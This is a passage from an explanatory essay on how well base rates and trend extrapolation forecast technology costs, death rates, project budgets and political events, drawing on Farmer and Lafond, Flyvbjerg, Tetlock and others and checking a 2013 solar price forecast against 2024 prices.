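When the drift is estimated from five past steps, the error in that estimate adds as much error to a five-year forecast as future shocks do. In a 20-year forecast, it adds four times as much as the shocks. A longer record helps mostly by improving the estimate of the drift, provided the drift has stayed the same.

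The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 steps to 16, the errors shrank by about as much as they should if drift and volatility are constant. If drifts had often changed, longer records would soon have stopped helping, because the older data would have been misleading. Farmer and Lafond accept that structural breaks occur in their data, and conclude only that the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

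### Good and bad years come in runs

Although the errors grew at the right pace, they were too big. The formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond's remedy was to let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

step(t) = d + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

Here d is the drift, v(t) is this year's new shock, and θ (theta) is the share of last year's shock that is added to this year's step. They set θ at 0.63 for every technology. If an unexpected improvement lowers the log cost by 0.10 this year, next year's step will be 0.063 lower on average, so the shock eventually lowers the log cost by 0.163.

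This explains why forecasts that assume an uncorrelated walk are overconfident. A shock of size 1 eventually moves the cost by 1.63, which is 2.66 when squared, but the variance of a single yearly step is only 1 + 0.63², or 1.40. A forecaster who measures volatility from yearly steps and assumes they are independent will therefore expect long-run squared errors about half as large as they should be. Before squaring, the real errors are about 1.4 times the expected ones.

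Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the real ones. When they estimated θ from the separate technologies instead, the average was only about 0.25. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk over each year creates a correlation of about 0.25 between successive changes, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.27. Yearly averaging could therefore account for nearly all of the lower estimate, but not for the gap between it and 0.63. Slowly changing drifts would explain that gap, in which case the 0.63 partly compensates for changes in drift that the model leaves out.

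Still, one value of θ might not have worked at all 20 horizons. With θ at 0.63, both the size and the distribution of the errors passed Farmer and Lafond's statistical tests, while the uncorrelated version clearly failed. A series with correlated steps isn't strictly a random walk, but the correlation matters mainly for the margin of error, since using it to improve the forecasts themselves reduced errors by only a few percent.

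### A lot of milk, and no nuclear power

The 6,391 hindcasts come disproportionately from technologies with long records, which allow many more starting dates. American milk has 79 years of data, while most of the chemicals have fewer than 20. Based on the record lengths Farmer and Lafond list, milk supplies 1,270 of the hindcasts, about a fifth. Only nine technologies have records long enough for hindcasts 20 years ahead, and milk supplies 54 of those 121 hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond report that the results didn't change qualitatively when they gave every technology equal weight or removed a random half of the technologies.

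The choice of technologies is harder to excuse. The 13 that they excluded for lack of significant improvement include nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and gas pipelines. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record, including the years being hindcast, which no forecaster at the time could have done. Suppose a technology gets cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten. Forecasts made in year ten would be badly wrong, but the technology would show no improvement over the full 20 years, so the test would exclude it and its forecast errors. Removing random halves of the remaining 53 can't reveal this problem, because all 53 passed the same filter.

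The sample was also filtered at an earlier stage, because Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, and technologies that fail young tend to leave little behind. The results therefore apply most directly to technologies that will keep improving, and nobody can know for certain beforehand which those are. The real margins for a promising technology today are probably wider than the formula gives.

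A random walk may still be useful for the technologies they left out. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, consistent with a random walk without drift. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. A forecaster who extended the rising trend might have done better.

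### The solar forecast after eleven years

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of future solar panel prices. The price had fallen from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 33 yearly price changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, but gave a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

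For 2024, eleven years ahead, the median forecast is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 11) = $0.27

For the margin of error, h + h²/m is 11 + 121/33, or 14.7. The carried-over shocks raise this to 26.6. Multiplying by the squared volatility, 0.0225, gives a variance of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.77 on the log scale. Two standard deviations either way means multiplying or dividing the central forecast by about 4.7, which gives a range of about $0.06 to $1.28.

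A market update from NLR, an American government energy laboratory, gives a global spot price of $0.09 per watt in December 2024. A trade article, pv Europe's *ITRPV*, puts it at $0.08. American consumer prices had risen by about 35% since 2013, so these prices equal 6 or 7 cents in 2013 dollars.

The price was therefore just inside the range, 1.8 to 2 standard deviations below the median. Under the model, a price that low had a 2% to 4% chance. The median was too high by a factor of four, while a naive forecast of no change would have been too high by a factor of twelve. Without the carried-over shocks, the range would have been about $0.09 to $0.86, and the price would have fallen below it.

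How accurate the forecast looks also depends on whose price we use. IEA PVPS's *Trends 2025* (2025), from an international solar research programme, attributes prices low enough to threaten manufacturers' survival to extreme overcapacity since 2023. American buyers, in a market protected by tariffs, were paying $0.29 per watt in late 2024, according to NLR. That is about $0.22 in 2013 dollars, close to the median. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, use a global figure for 2023 equal to about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast for 2023 was $0.30.

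Spot prices at the bottom of a glut are a harsh test, but the volatility is supposed to account for gluts. I would count this as a pass for the range and a mediocre result for the median. Testing whether the ranges are calibrated would require many such forecasts, and this is only one technology over one period.

PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* puts the price at about $0.09 at the end of 2025, slightly up on the year before. Anyone forecasting from a fixed trend line would have expected a much larger recovery, whereas a random walk forecast starts from 2024's price. One year without a fall doesn't show that the decline is over, because with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, about one year in four should bring no fall.

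### Does time make things cheaper, or production?

The forecasts so far depend only on the date. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, and Farmer and Lafond use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year. An older rule relates costs to experience instead. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled.

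Solar panel prices fell by about 26% with each doubling of cumulative production between 1976 and 2025, according to *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), the industry roadmap from the German engineering association VDMA. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, and Wright's law implies that prices fall by about 11% a year, which is nearly the same as the trend over time. As long as production keeps growing at a steady percentage, Wright's law and the trend over time give the same forecast, and it is hard to tell them apart using past data.

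Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 products with the same hindcasting method. They described it, too, as a kind of random walk:

change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + shock

Here ω (omega) measures how strongly experience lowers costs. Wright's law and Moore's law performed about equally well, even though Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the advantage of knowing the actual later production figures, much as Meese and Rogoff gave their exchange-rate models the actual later state of the economy. The error formula from Lafond and colleagues also shows that Wright's law works best when past production has grown unevenly. If production surges and then slows, forecasters can see how costs respond to each change, but if it grows smoothly, the effect of experience is hard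 to separate from the effect of time. Production had grown rather smoothly for most of the 51 products.

Whether production causes the fall in costs is a separate question, which matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so causation can run the other way. Lafond and colleagues mention research by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee on technologies that improved substantially before anyone had produced much of them. But Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War, when governments ordered huge quantities of equipment for reasons that had little to do with its price. The study indicates that raising demand did lower costs, although Wright's law and a simple trend over time predicted about equally well.

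The two laws will give different forecasts once growth slows, as it eventually must. If cumulative production of solar panels grew by only 10% a year, Wright's law would predict price falls of about 4% a year instead of 11%. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. They expect solar electricity in 2050 to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour if the trend over time continues, or $12 to $15 if Wright's law holds and deployment follows plausible scenarios. They consider this difference small compared with the other uncertainties.

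A forecaster using Wright's law also has to forecast production. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) does this with S-curves, in which a technology spreads slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Its 90% range for solar output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16, or four doublings. If cumulative production were uncertain by the same factor, the price predicted by Wright's law would be uncertain by a factor of more than three.

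### Newer evidence, and the problem of wind

Baumgärtner and Farmer report that forecasts of renewable costs made with Farmer and Lafond's method have so far mostly stayed within their 95% ranges. The large computer models that climate researchers use for planning did much worse in the past, greatly overestimating what renewables would cost. This is encouraging, but Farmer is an author of every study of technology costs I have described so far that supports the method, so a test by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence than another from his.

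The same paper gives a good reason not to extend every trend. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm (foundations, cables, installation and permits) haven't fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suspect that bigger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to put up. Solar farms don't have this problem, and both panels and installation have become about 12% cheaper a year.

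When one part of a cost falls and another doesn't, the total can't keep falling at a steady rate. Suppose half of a $100 cost falls by 12% a year and the other half doesn't change. The total falls by 6% in the first year. After ten years the shrinking half is down to about $14, and the total is falling by less than 3% a year. Neither part's trend has changed, but a forecaster who estimated one drift for the total would be more and more wrong.

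On this basis, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall below about $35. But the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) gives an average of $33 for new onshore wind farms, which is already below that floor. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the agency's average gives most weight to the countries that build the most, chiefly China, where turbines are much cheaper. Even so, the height of the floor is evidently less certain than the argument that there is one.

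The fall in solar costs may be slowing too. In IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2024*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2025) still projected that the cost of building a solar farm would drop from $691 per kilowatt in 2024 to $388 in 2029, or about 11% a year, compared with 13.5% a year since 2010. A year later, IRENA reported that the cost of solar electricity had stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025 and that renewable costs were "stabilising". It is too early to say whether the drift has changed or whether these were a couple of unlucky steps.

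Adding information doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports an attempt to predict whether the best performance in various technical capabilities would advance in a given year. One model used four facts about past advances, and another added twenty measures of the products on the market. From 2005 to 2023, the additional measures made the predictions worse in most years, and when the larger model gave a high probability of an advance, that probability was usually too high. Goyal and Welch found something similar when they tried to predict share returns.

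### Death rates

A base rate counted from past deaths misleads when medicine improves, but the pace of improvement may be steadier than the death rate itself. In 1992 the demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter used this idea to forecast American mortality. Their model is

log death rate at age x in year t = a(x) + b(x) × k(t)

The term a(x) is the typical level of mortality at age x. The index k(t) is a single number for how deadly year t is overall, and b(x) is how strongly the death rate at age x responds to it. If b is twice as large for infants as for people of 60, a fall in k that cuts the death rate at 60 by 10% cuts the infant death rate by 19%.

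Lee and Carter forecast k as a random walk with drift. Between 1933 and 1987, k fell at a fairly constant rate, even though life expectancy rose more and more slowly. They forecast that American life expectancy would reach 86 in 2065, with a range of about 80 to 90.

In 2001 Lee and Timothy Miller checked how the method would have performed earlier in the 20th century. Actual life expectancy fell within the 95% range 97% of the time, but this average combines ranges that were too wide for forecasts of up to 40 years with ranges that were too narrow beyond 50. The method also tended to underestimate gains in life expectancy, though the US Social Security Administration's official forecasts underestimated them by more.

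The model has been less accurate in recent years. American life expectancy rose only from 78.7 in 2010 to 78.8 in 2019, while Lee and Carter's average rate of improvement would have added more than a year. It then fell to 76.4 in 2021 because of Covid-19 and recovered to 78.4 by 2023. Lee and Carter had treated the influenza of 1918 as a one-off when estimating the drift and volatility, and their ranges made no allowance for another pandemic. Leaving 1918 out of the pool of past steps was a judgement, and it made the forecasts look more certain than they were.

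Forecasts of life expectancy based on biological limits have often been less accurate than extending the trend. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel plotted the life expectancy of women in whichever country led the world each year. It rose from about 45 in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000, at a nearly constant rate of about two and a half years per decade. Over the same period, experts repeatedly announced ceilings on life expectancy, and on average it passed them about five years after publication. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at 64.75 years. Women's life expectancy in New Zealand had already exceeded that, but Dublin didn't have the figures.

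The experts may have gone wrong by asking what known methods could achieve. As Popper would have expected, they couldn't include treatments that nobody had discovered yet. Oeppen and Vaupel's line included the effects of those treatments without identifying them.

But the increase has since slowed. Japanese women's life expectancy rose from 84.6 in 2000 to 87.1 in 2023, little more than one year per decade. Women in Hong Kong, who have recently led the world, live only about a year longer. The old rate would have taken the record past 90 by then. The trend had held for 160 years and proved many experts wrong, but it became too optimistic within about two decades of its publication.

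### Why progress can be steady

Deutsch asks why an old rate of improvement should continue. One answer is that many small contributions add up to a steadier total than a few large ones. If 100 independent improvements each cut a cost by 0.1% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, together they cut it by 10% with a standard deviation of 1%. If a single improvement supplied the whole 10%, with the same relative uncertainty, the standard deviation would be 10%. Solar panel costs are much more volatile than the first case implies, probably because some causes, such as the price of silicon or a glut of factories, affect every manufacturer at once.

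This explains why the total might be smooth, but not why the average stays the same from one decade to the next. One might expect it to fall as people use up the easy ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb argue that this is what happens, and that growing effort has hidden it. They split the rate of improvement into two factors:

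rate of improvement = number of researchers × improvement per researcher

The number of transistors on a computer chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, the pace of Moore's law. But by 2014 sustaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers, so the improvement per researcher had fallen by a factor of about 18, or nearly 7% a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

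If this is right, the drift is steady because large growth in the number of researchers happens to offset a large fall in the productivity of each. Nothing guarantees that balance, though firms have a reason to roughly maintain it, since a chip maker that falls behind the expected pace loses customers to one that doesn't. If chip companies had stopped adding researchers and the productivity of each had kept falling by 7% a year, the rate of improvement would have halved in about ten years.

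A sudden rise in effort could speed up improvement beyond the trend. In this simple equation, doubling the number of researchers immediately doubles the rate of improvement. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some researchers would duplicate each other's work, and experiments and factories take time. It might also wear off, if ideas get harder to find as progress accumulates rather than as years go by. But if the increase were large enough, for instance because AI systems took over much of the research, a forecaster would still be using a drift estimated from decades when effort grew gradually. Farmer and Lafond's margins of error come from similar decades, so they wouldn't allow for such an increase either.

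## How well do base rates forecast human affairs, and how far ahead?

Base rates often forecast the cost of a project, or the next few years of politics, better than experts who reason from the details of the case. There is some encouraging evidence for forecasts more than ten years ahead, but very little of it, and it mostly concerns things that seldom change.

### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the team needed to finish, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely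 used the curriculum. Flyvbjerg (2006) retells the story in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* to explain a distinction that Kahneman drew with Amos Tversky and Dan Lovallo.

The inside view of a project is based on its plan, its staff and the obstacles they expect. The outside view leaves out those details and relies on a base rate, which is how similar projects turned out. The curriculum expert already knew enough to take the outside view, but he didn't do so until someone asked.

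A plan can include only the problems that planners think of, and even small risks add up. If a project has ten stages, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The records of past projects include the effects of resignations, quarrels and bad weather that nobody wrote into their plans, much as a technology's past costs include the effects of inventions that nobody foresaw.

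Drawing people's attention to outside information helps, though not always enough. Flyvbjerg describes new college students who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, that group's average expectation was 20% lower, but the students were still overconfident.

### From past overruns to a budget

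Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects completed projects of the same kind, works out how far each one exceeded its estimated cost, and uses the distribution of those overruns to adjust the new estimate. The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, with reference classes of 172 road projects and 46 rail projects. Adjusted for inflation, half of the rail projects had overrun by no more than about 40%, and 80% by no more than 57%.

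The first recorded use was for a tram line in Edinburgh that same year. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism. The consultants Ove Arup applied the rail figures instead:

£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million, for a 50% chance of staying within budget

£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million, for an 80% chance

Flyvbjerg recommends the lower figure, the median overrun, for investors with many projects, who can use savings on some to pay for overruns on others. Strictly speaking, they need the average, which is usually higher because a few projects go badly wrong. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), 6% of 63 light-rail projects had overrun by at least 143%.

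The tram's promoters didn't adopt Arup's figures. In 2005 they classified the scheme as "standard civil engineering", whose reference class was three road projects. The allowance based on that class was 44%, but they cut it to 24% because they believed they were managing the risks well. By 2007 they were allowing only 15% on construction costs, and thought this gave them a 90% chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the eventual overrun at 52%. The promoters revised their estimate several times, so the comparison is rough, but 52% is far above their allowances and just below the 57% based on the rail class.

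### Did adjusted budgets do better?

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average cost overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in a 2002 review of 50 earlier public projects. Each project was supposed to have a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% did. Park also studied 68 American projects whose planners had simulated the risks without using a reference class. Those projects were supposed to have a 70% chance of staying within budget, but only 53% did.

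The fall from 38% to 5% exaggerates the improvement. The earlier review covered many kinds of public project, whereas 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads, which tend to overrun less. In Flyvbjerg's figures, the average road overran by about 20%. Adding 15% to every road budget, as the 2004 guidance suggested for a 50% chance of staying within budget, would reduce that average to about 4% (1.20/1.15 = 1.04) even if planners and builders behaved as before. Park's result is therefore good evidence that the old base rate continued to hold, but not that people changed how they run projects.

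The individual forecasts also remained imprecise. The British overruns had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American ones. A reference class can correct the average error without identifying which projects will overrun.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies and found mostly favourable results for the method, though many of the tests were hindcasts or covered a single project. Road planners in Iceland, however, had little to gain because their estimates were already fairly accurate. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, adjusting the cost estimates would have prevented some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic benefit.

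### Why better engineering hasn't ended overruns

Flyvbjerg reports no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over 70 years, although engineers learned a great deal in that time. Part of the reason is that an overrun compares the actual cost with the estimate, and new engineering knowledge can lower both. Suppose planners estimate that a tunnel will cost £100 million, and it costs £140 million. If a better drilling machine cuts both figures by 20%, they become £80 million and £112 million, and the overrun is still 40%.

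The causes of overruns also have little to do with engineering knowledge. People are optimistic about their own plans. Cities compete for government money, so a city that gives an honest estimate may lose to one that doesn't. Each site has its own ground conditions, buried pipes and neighbours, and experience elsewhere is only a partial guide to them.

Flyvbjerg argues that if the errors were merely technical, they would average about zero and shrink as methods improved. His critics, including Peter Love, attribute overruns more to complexity and design changes, and point out that estimators can be pessimistic too. An average overrun above zero doesn't in itself prove bias. Costs can rise much further than they can fall, so a planner who honestly states the most likely cost will underestimate on average.

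This disagreement matters less for forecasting the next project than for judging when the base rate might change. If incentives cause most overruns, making cities pay for their own would probably reduce them. Reference-class forecasting could also change the rate it relies on. Cantarelli and colleagues mention the worry that sponsors will submit lower estimates if they know someone will raise them later. A forecaster who adds the old 40% to a rail budget that already includes it will count the same overruns twice.

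### Political experts and simple extrapolation

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts for many years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the online magazine Cato Unbound, the experts made about 28,000 predictions. On average they did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big idea to everything.

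Tetlock thinks people have exaggerated how badly the experts did. In the original study, experts had trouble beating base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, mostly one to five years ahead. They also struggled to beat experts from other fields. But *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, stresses that the study didn't show experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

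He and Barbara Mellers next ran the Good Judgment Project, which looked for better forecasters and won a tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, teams gave probabilities for hundreds of events, usually more than a month but less than a year ahead. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

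They graded the answers with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe how the project's best forecasters tended to work. Asked whether a particular American family owns a pet, they would first look up the share of American households that do (about 62%), and only then consider what they knew about the family. The same approach works for political questions. Suppose that one in five coalition governments of a certain kind falls within a year, so the odds of a fall are 1 to 4. A party in the coalition then threatens to leave, and such threats have been three times as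 common before a fall as at other times. Tripling the odds gives 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. Someone who started from the threat might have said 80%.

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training forecasters improved accuracy by 8–12% and selecting the best ones improved it by 25–40%. The tournament's short horizons probably helped too.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The 2024 study is one of the few to check forecasts made 25 years earlier. Tetlock asked small groups of experts, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. Most participants spent about an hour on the nuclear questions.

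Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose topics that seldom change. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions involved a change. The table gives average Brier scores across all three horizons. The base-rate forecaster in the first column gives every question on a topic the same probability, the overall frequency of change.

| Topic | Base rate | Specialists | Other experts |
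|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.077 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.128 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists' error scores were less than half the base-rate forecaster's, and other experts' were about a quarter lower than the base-rate forecaster's. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other experts. On borders, both groups beat the base rate by about a quarter, and specialist knowledge made no clear difference. Tetlock and colleagues also compared the forecasters with a stricter benchmark that used the actual frequency for each horizon. Nuclear specialists and both groups of border forecasters still beat it.

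The specialists could evidently tell likely nuclear powers from unlikely ones a long way ahead. Tetlock and colleagues measured this by the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. For the 25-year forecasts, that chance was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for the others. In 1997, one specialist reasoned that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them, and that South Asia and North Korea were the places to worry about.

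These results rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the study counts Pakistan and North Korea twice because both surveys included them. The base rate was easier to beat because it gave Sweden the same chance as Pakistan, although it also had the advantage of using frequencies that nobody could have known in advance.

The forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues estimate, by a long extrapolation from three horizons, that border forecasts made a little over 50 years ahead would be no better than always saying 50%.

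Some of the long-range errors came from simple arithmetic. If an event has the same independent chance f in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance in five years therefore implies a 41% chance in 25 years. Most forecasters who gave a five-year chance of at least 10% raised it less for the longer periods than the formula implies. But the formula assumes that the risk stays constant, which is itself a forecast.

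Researchers can also score forecasts only against the history that happened. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if someone had, and there is no way to know how close that came to happening.

### How little anyone has checked beyond ten years

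In 2015 Tetlock and Gardner wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. The nuclear forecasts are a modest counterexample. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out that expert accuracy in Tetlock's earlier data fell towards chance over five years but stayed above it. But Tarsney also cites a 2013 study which concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses. He knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead.

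Old forecasts are hard to score even when plenty survive. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, reports that many were too vague to judge or depended on information no longer available. Few came with probabilities, so nobody can check whether the rest were calibrated.

A precise forecast can also be right without showing much skill. One of the essay's examples is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It came close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, but continuing the mid-1970s growth rate of about 1.8% a year would have given 6.4 billion, so it barely improved on a naive forecast.

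Hindcasts of technology costs and death rates reach 20 years or more, but people measure these quantities every year. For political events, the evidence beyond ten years is mostly a few small surveys and collections of old predictions that are hard to grade.

### Which class does a case belong to?

Most cases, like the commuter's train, belong to several reference classes with different rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Three countries declared themselves nuclear powers in the 25 years after 1988. That is 14% of the 21 candidates on Tetlock's 1988 list, but only about 1.5% of the world's 200 or so states. His team left out countries like Iceland because they were implausible, so some expert judgement had gone into the base rate before anyone made a forecast.

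The Edinburgh tram shows how much money can depend on the choice. In *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), the consultancy Oxford Global Projects recalculated the British figures from a much larger version of Flyvbjerg's database. Applying the old and new classes to the original £255 million estimate gives these budgets:

| Reference class | Projects | Budget for a 50% chance | Budget for an 80% chance |
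|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, 2004 | 46 | £357 million | £400 million |
| Rail, 2020 | 355 | £303 million | £408 million |
| British rail only, 2020 | 18 | £286 million | £428 million |
| Roads, 2004 | 172 | £293 million | £337 million |
| Roads, 2020 | 977 | £296 million | £375 million |

The median rail overrun fell from 40% to 19% when the database grew, while the 80th percentile barely changed. The larger database contains different projects, which could explain the drop even if nobody got better at building railways. British railways seem the closest match for a British tram, but there are only 18 of them, so three or four bad projects determine the 80th percentile.

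The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which leaves open how many cases are enough. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest at least 20 to 30 projects, and the 2020 update tested whether different types of project had overrun by similar amounts before combining them. Setting such rules in advance makes it harder to pick a class because it suits the forecaster, as the tram's promoters arguably did when they compared it with three roads.

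Forecasters can also combine classes. One standard method takes a weighted average of a narrow class's rate and a broad one's:

combined rate = (n × narrow rate + k × broad rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class, and the forecaster sets k higher the more alike they expect the narrow classes to be. The commuter from the first section had seen 6 late trains on 12 Mondays, and 12 late trains on all 60 weekday mornings. With k = 12, the forecast for next Monday is 35%, halfway between 50% and 20%. If trains are rarely much worse on one weekday than another, k might be 48, which lowers the forecast to 26%. The Monday rate gets more weight as the commuter observes more Mondays.

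Other methods weight each past case by its similarity to the one being forecast. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Lovallo and two colleagues tested this in 2012 and found that it forecast better than a regression model. Judging similarity brings back some of the inside view, though, because people who think their project is special will find few past failures that resemble it.

The inside view can still be useful if such estimates have had some success in the past. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a procedure in which planners make their own estimate and then move it towards the average of the reference class. The better such estimates have predicted differences between past projects, the less the planners move it. Suppose the average overrun is 40%, a team expects 10%, and past estimates justify giving the team's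 difference from the average a weight of 0.3. The adjusted forecast is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40), or 31%. If earlier teams' estimates had no relation to what happened, the weight would be zero, however persuasive the team's reasons, and the forecast would be 40%.

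## When do past frequencies mislead?

Even if a forecaster chooses a good reference class and counts its cases correctly, the forecast can be badly wrong when the next case comes from a different pool than the past ones. A discovery may have changed the causes, each event may alter the chances of the next, or people may change a frequency by acting on it. The records may also leave out failures.

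### A broken leg and a new drug

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and personality to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. It gives a probability of 90%. Then the forecaster learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The 90% may summarise earlier evenings well, but he could walk normally on nearly all of them.

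Meehl had compared clinicians' predictions, such as psychologists' forecasts of how patients would fare, with those of simple statistical rules. The rules usually did at least as well, so he didn't mean that people should feel free to overrule them. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl reports that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of 136 studies.

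Genuine exceptions like the broken leg are rare, and people tend to see more of them than there are. Suppose a formula is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an expert overrules it in 20. If 5 of those 20 are genuine exceptions, she corrects 5 mistakes and makes 15 new ones, so the score drops from 90 to 80. Overruling the formula helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it. The professor's broken leg easily meets that standard, because the injury is a definite fact with an obvious effect on an evening out.

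A new treatment can make a past death rate a poor guide, just as the broken leg does with the 90%. In the United States, the death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, after doctors began combining older drugs with new ones called protease inhibitors. A forecast of 1997 deaths based on the early 1990s would have been far too high, but a forecaster who had read the drug trials could have done better. A forecaster in 1985 had no such trials to read and could only have allowed a wide margin of error.

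### Forecasting in a static society

Past frequencies stay reliable for longer where people create little new knowledge. Walker asked Deutsch whether someone in Ming China could therefore have forecast better than an American can today. Deutsch replied that such a person would really have been assuming that nothing would change, and that almost every civilisation so far has stayed static until something destroyed it.

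If someone predicts every 25 years that the next 25 years of Deutsch's 400-year empire will be like the last, the first 15 forecasts are right and the 16th is wrong, so the forecaster has a perfect record just before the failure. Longer-range forecasts do worse. Someone who predicts 200 years ahead is wrong throughout the second half of the empire's life.

A forecaster can't learn when an empire will end by counting harvests or diseases inside it. Looking at how long empires last would work better, but someone who has lived in only one may not think to do this.

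### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. They haven't drawn a black one so far, and Bostrom thinks this was luck.

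Bostrom illustrates this luck with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Physicists might instead have found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He expects that individuals would then have destroyed many cities, whatever governments did to stop them. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

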